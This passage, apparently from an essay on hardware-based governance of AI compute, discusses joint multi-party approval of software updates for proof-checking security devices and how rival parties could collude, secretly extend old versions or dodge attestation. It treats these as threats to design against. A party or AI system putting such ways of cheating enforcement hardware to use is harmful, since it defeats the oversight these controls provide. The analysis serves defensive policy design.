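|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 59% | 1 in 10 billion |
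| 4 of 5 | 2 | 92% | about 1 in 20 million |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 99% | about 1 in 100,000 |

On these assumptions, four of five looks like a good compromise. But rivals may not act independently. Four companies could agree on a checker that rejects every proof from the fifth company's plant. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason.

A majority could also cheat by signing the new version and secretly extending the old one. A device that received only the extension could not detect that a newer version existed. Remote attestation can reveal which version a device runs, but an owner could keep some devices from being checked by claiming they had been lost. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers its signatures and will not sign conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

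The pipeline company has a simpler defence. Its controller can refuse permissions from any device that doesn't attest to K2, so the company doesn't need to force anybody to update. Rival states have no common controller to refuse access, so they would have to rely on retaliation or on enforcement inside the chips.

Rivals could also supply separate parts. Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two security processors, each from a different bloc. The device locks if their outputs differ. This redundancy would cost more, but they hope that security measures will be cheap enough for the proposal to remain viable even if their cost rises from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's.

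A proof-checking device could use a milder version of this, in which the plant and the pipeline company each choose a checker and the device opens the shared valve only if both checkers accept the proof. Either company could then repair its own checker without the other's signature. Even if the plant installed a checker that accepted everything, the pipeline company's checker would still have to accept the proof. However, either company could block every action.

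The two companies would still need to approve the shared parts together, including the software that keeps the checkers apart and compares their results. But these parts may need fewer updates than the checkers.

There is little practical experience with joint approval of this kind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and rates joint cryptographic control of AI training runs as speculative. Such control has no prototype, and it is unclear how to manage the keys, choose the signatories or proceed when a signatory does not respond. Joint approval of software updates raises the same questions.

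*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, because whoever controls enforcement could abuse it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight proposals for international agreements, from on-site inspections to kill switches. Its tables include no procedure for approving changes to the enforcement software, partly because the paper excludes questions of institutional design.

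The update process that Petrie and Aarne describe checks who signed an update, but it doesn't require evidence of what the update does or whether the signers tested it. It also has no fast route for soundness repairs. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a smaller majority could approve changes to a parameter within a fixed range, but K2 is a change to the code, so it would not qualify.

A proof could provide such a route. If the developers proved that K2 accepts nothing the old K rejects, the device could install K2 with fewer signatures. An independent checker would have to verify this proof, because the old K is unsound. This could work well for the plant, where the worst result would be a checker that rejects every proof and keeps the valves shut. Between rival states, the same rule would let a minority shut down everyone else's chips. Aarne and Petrie consider the opposite rule, under which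 updates can only loosen the restrictions. That would protect owners from new restrictions, but it would forbid K2, because repairing a soundness bug means rejecting proofs the old checker accepted.
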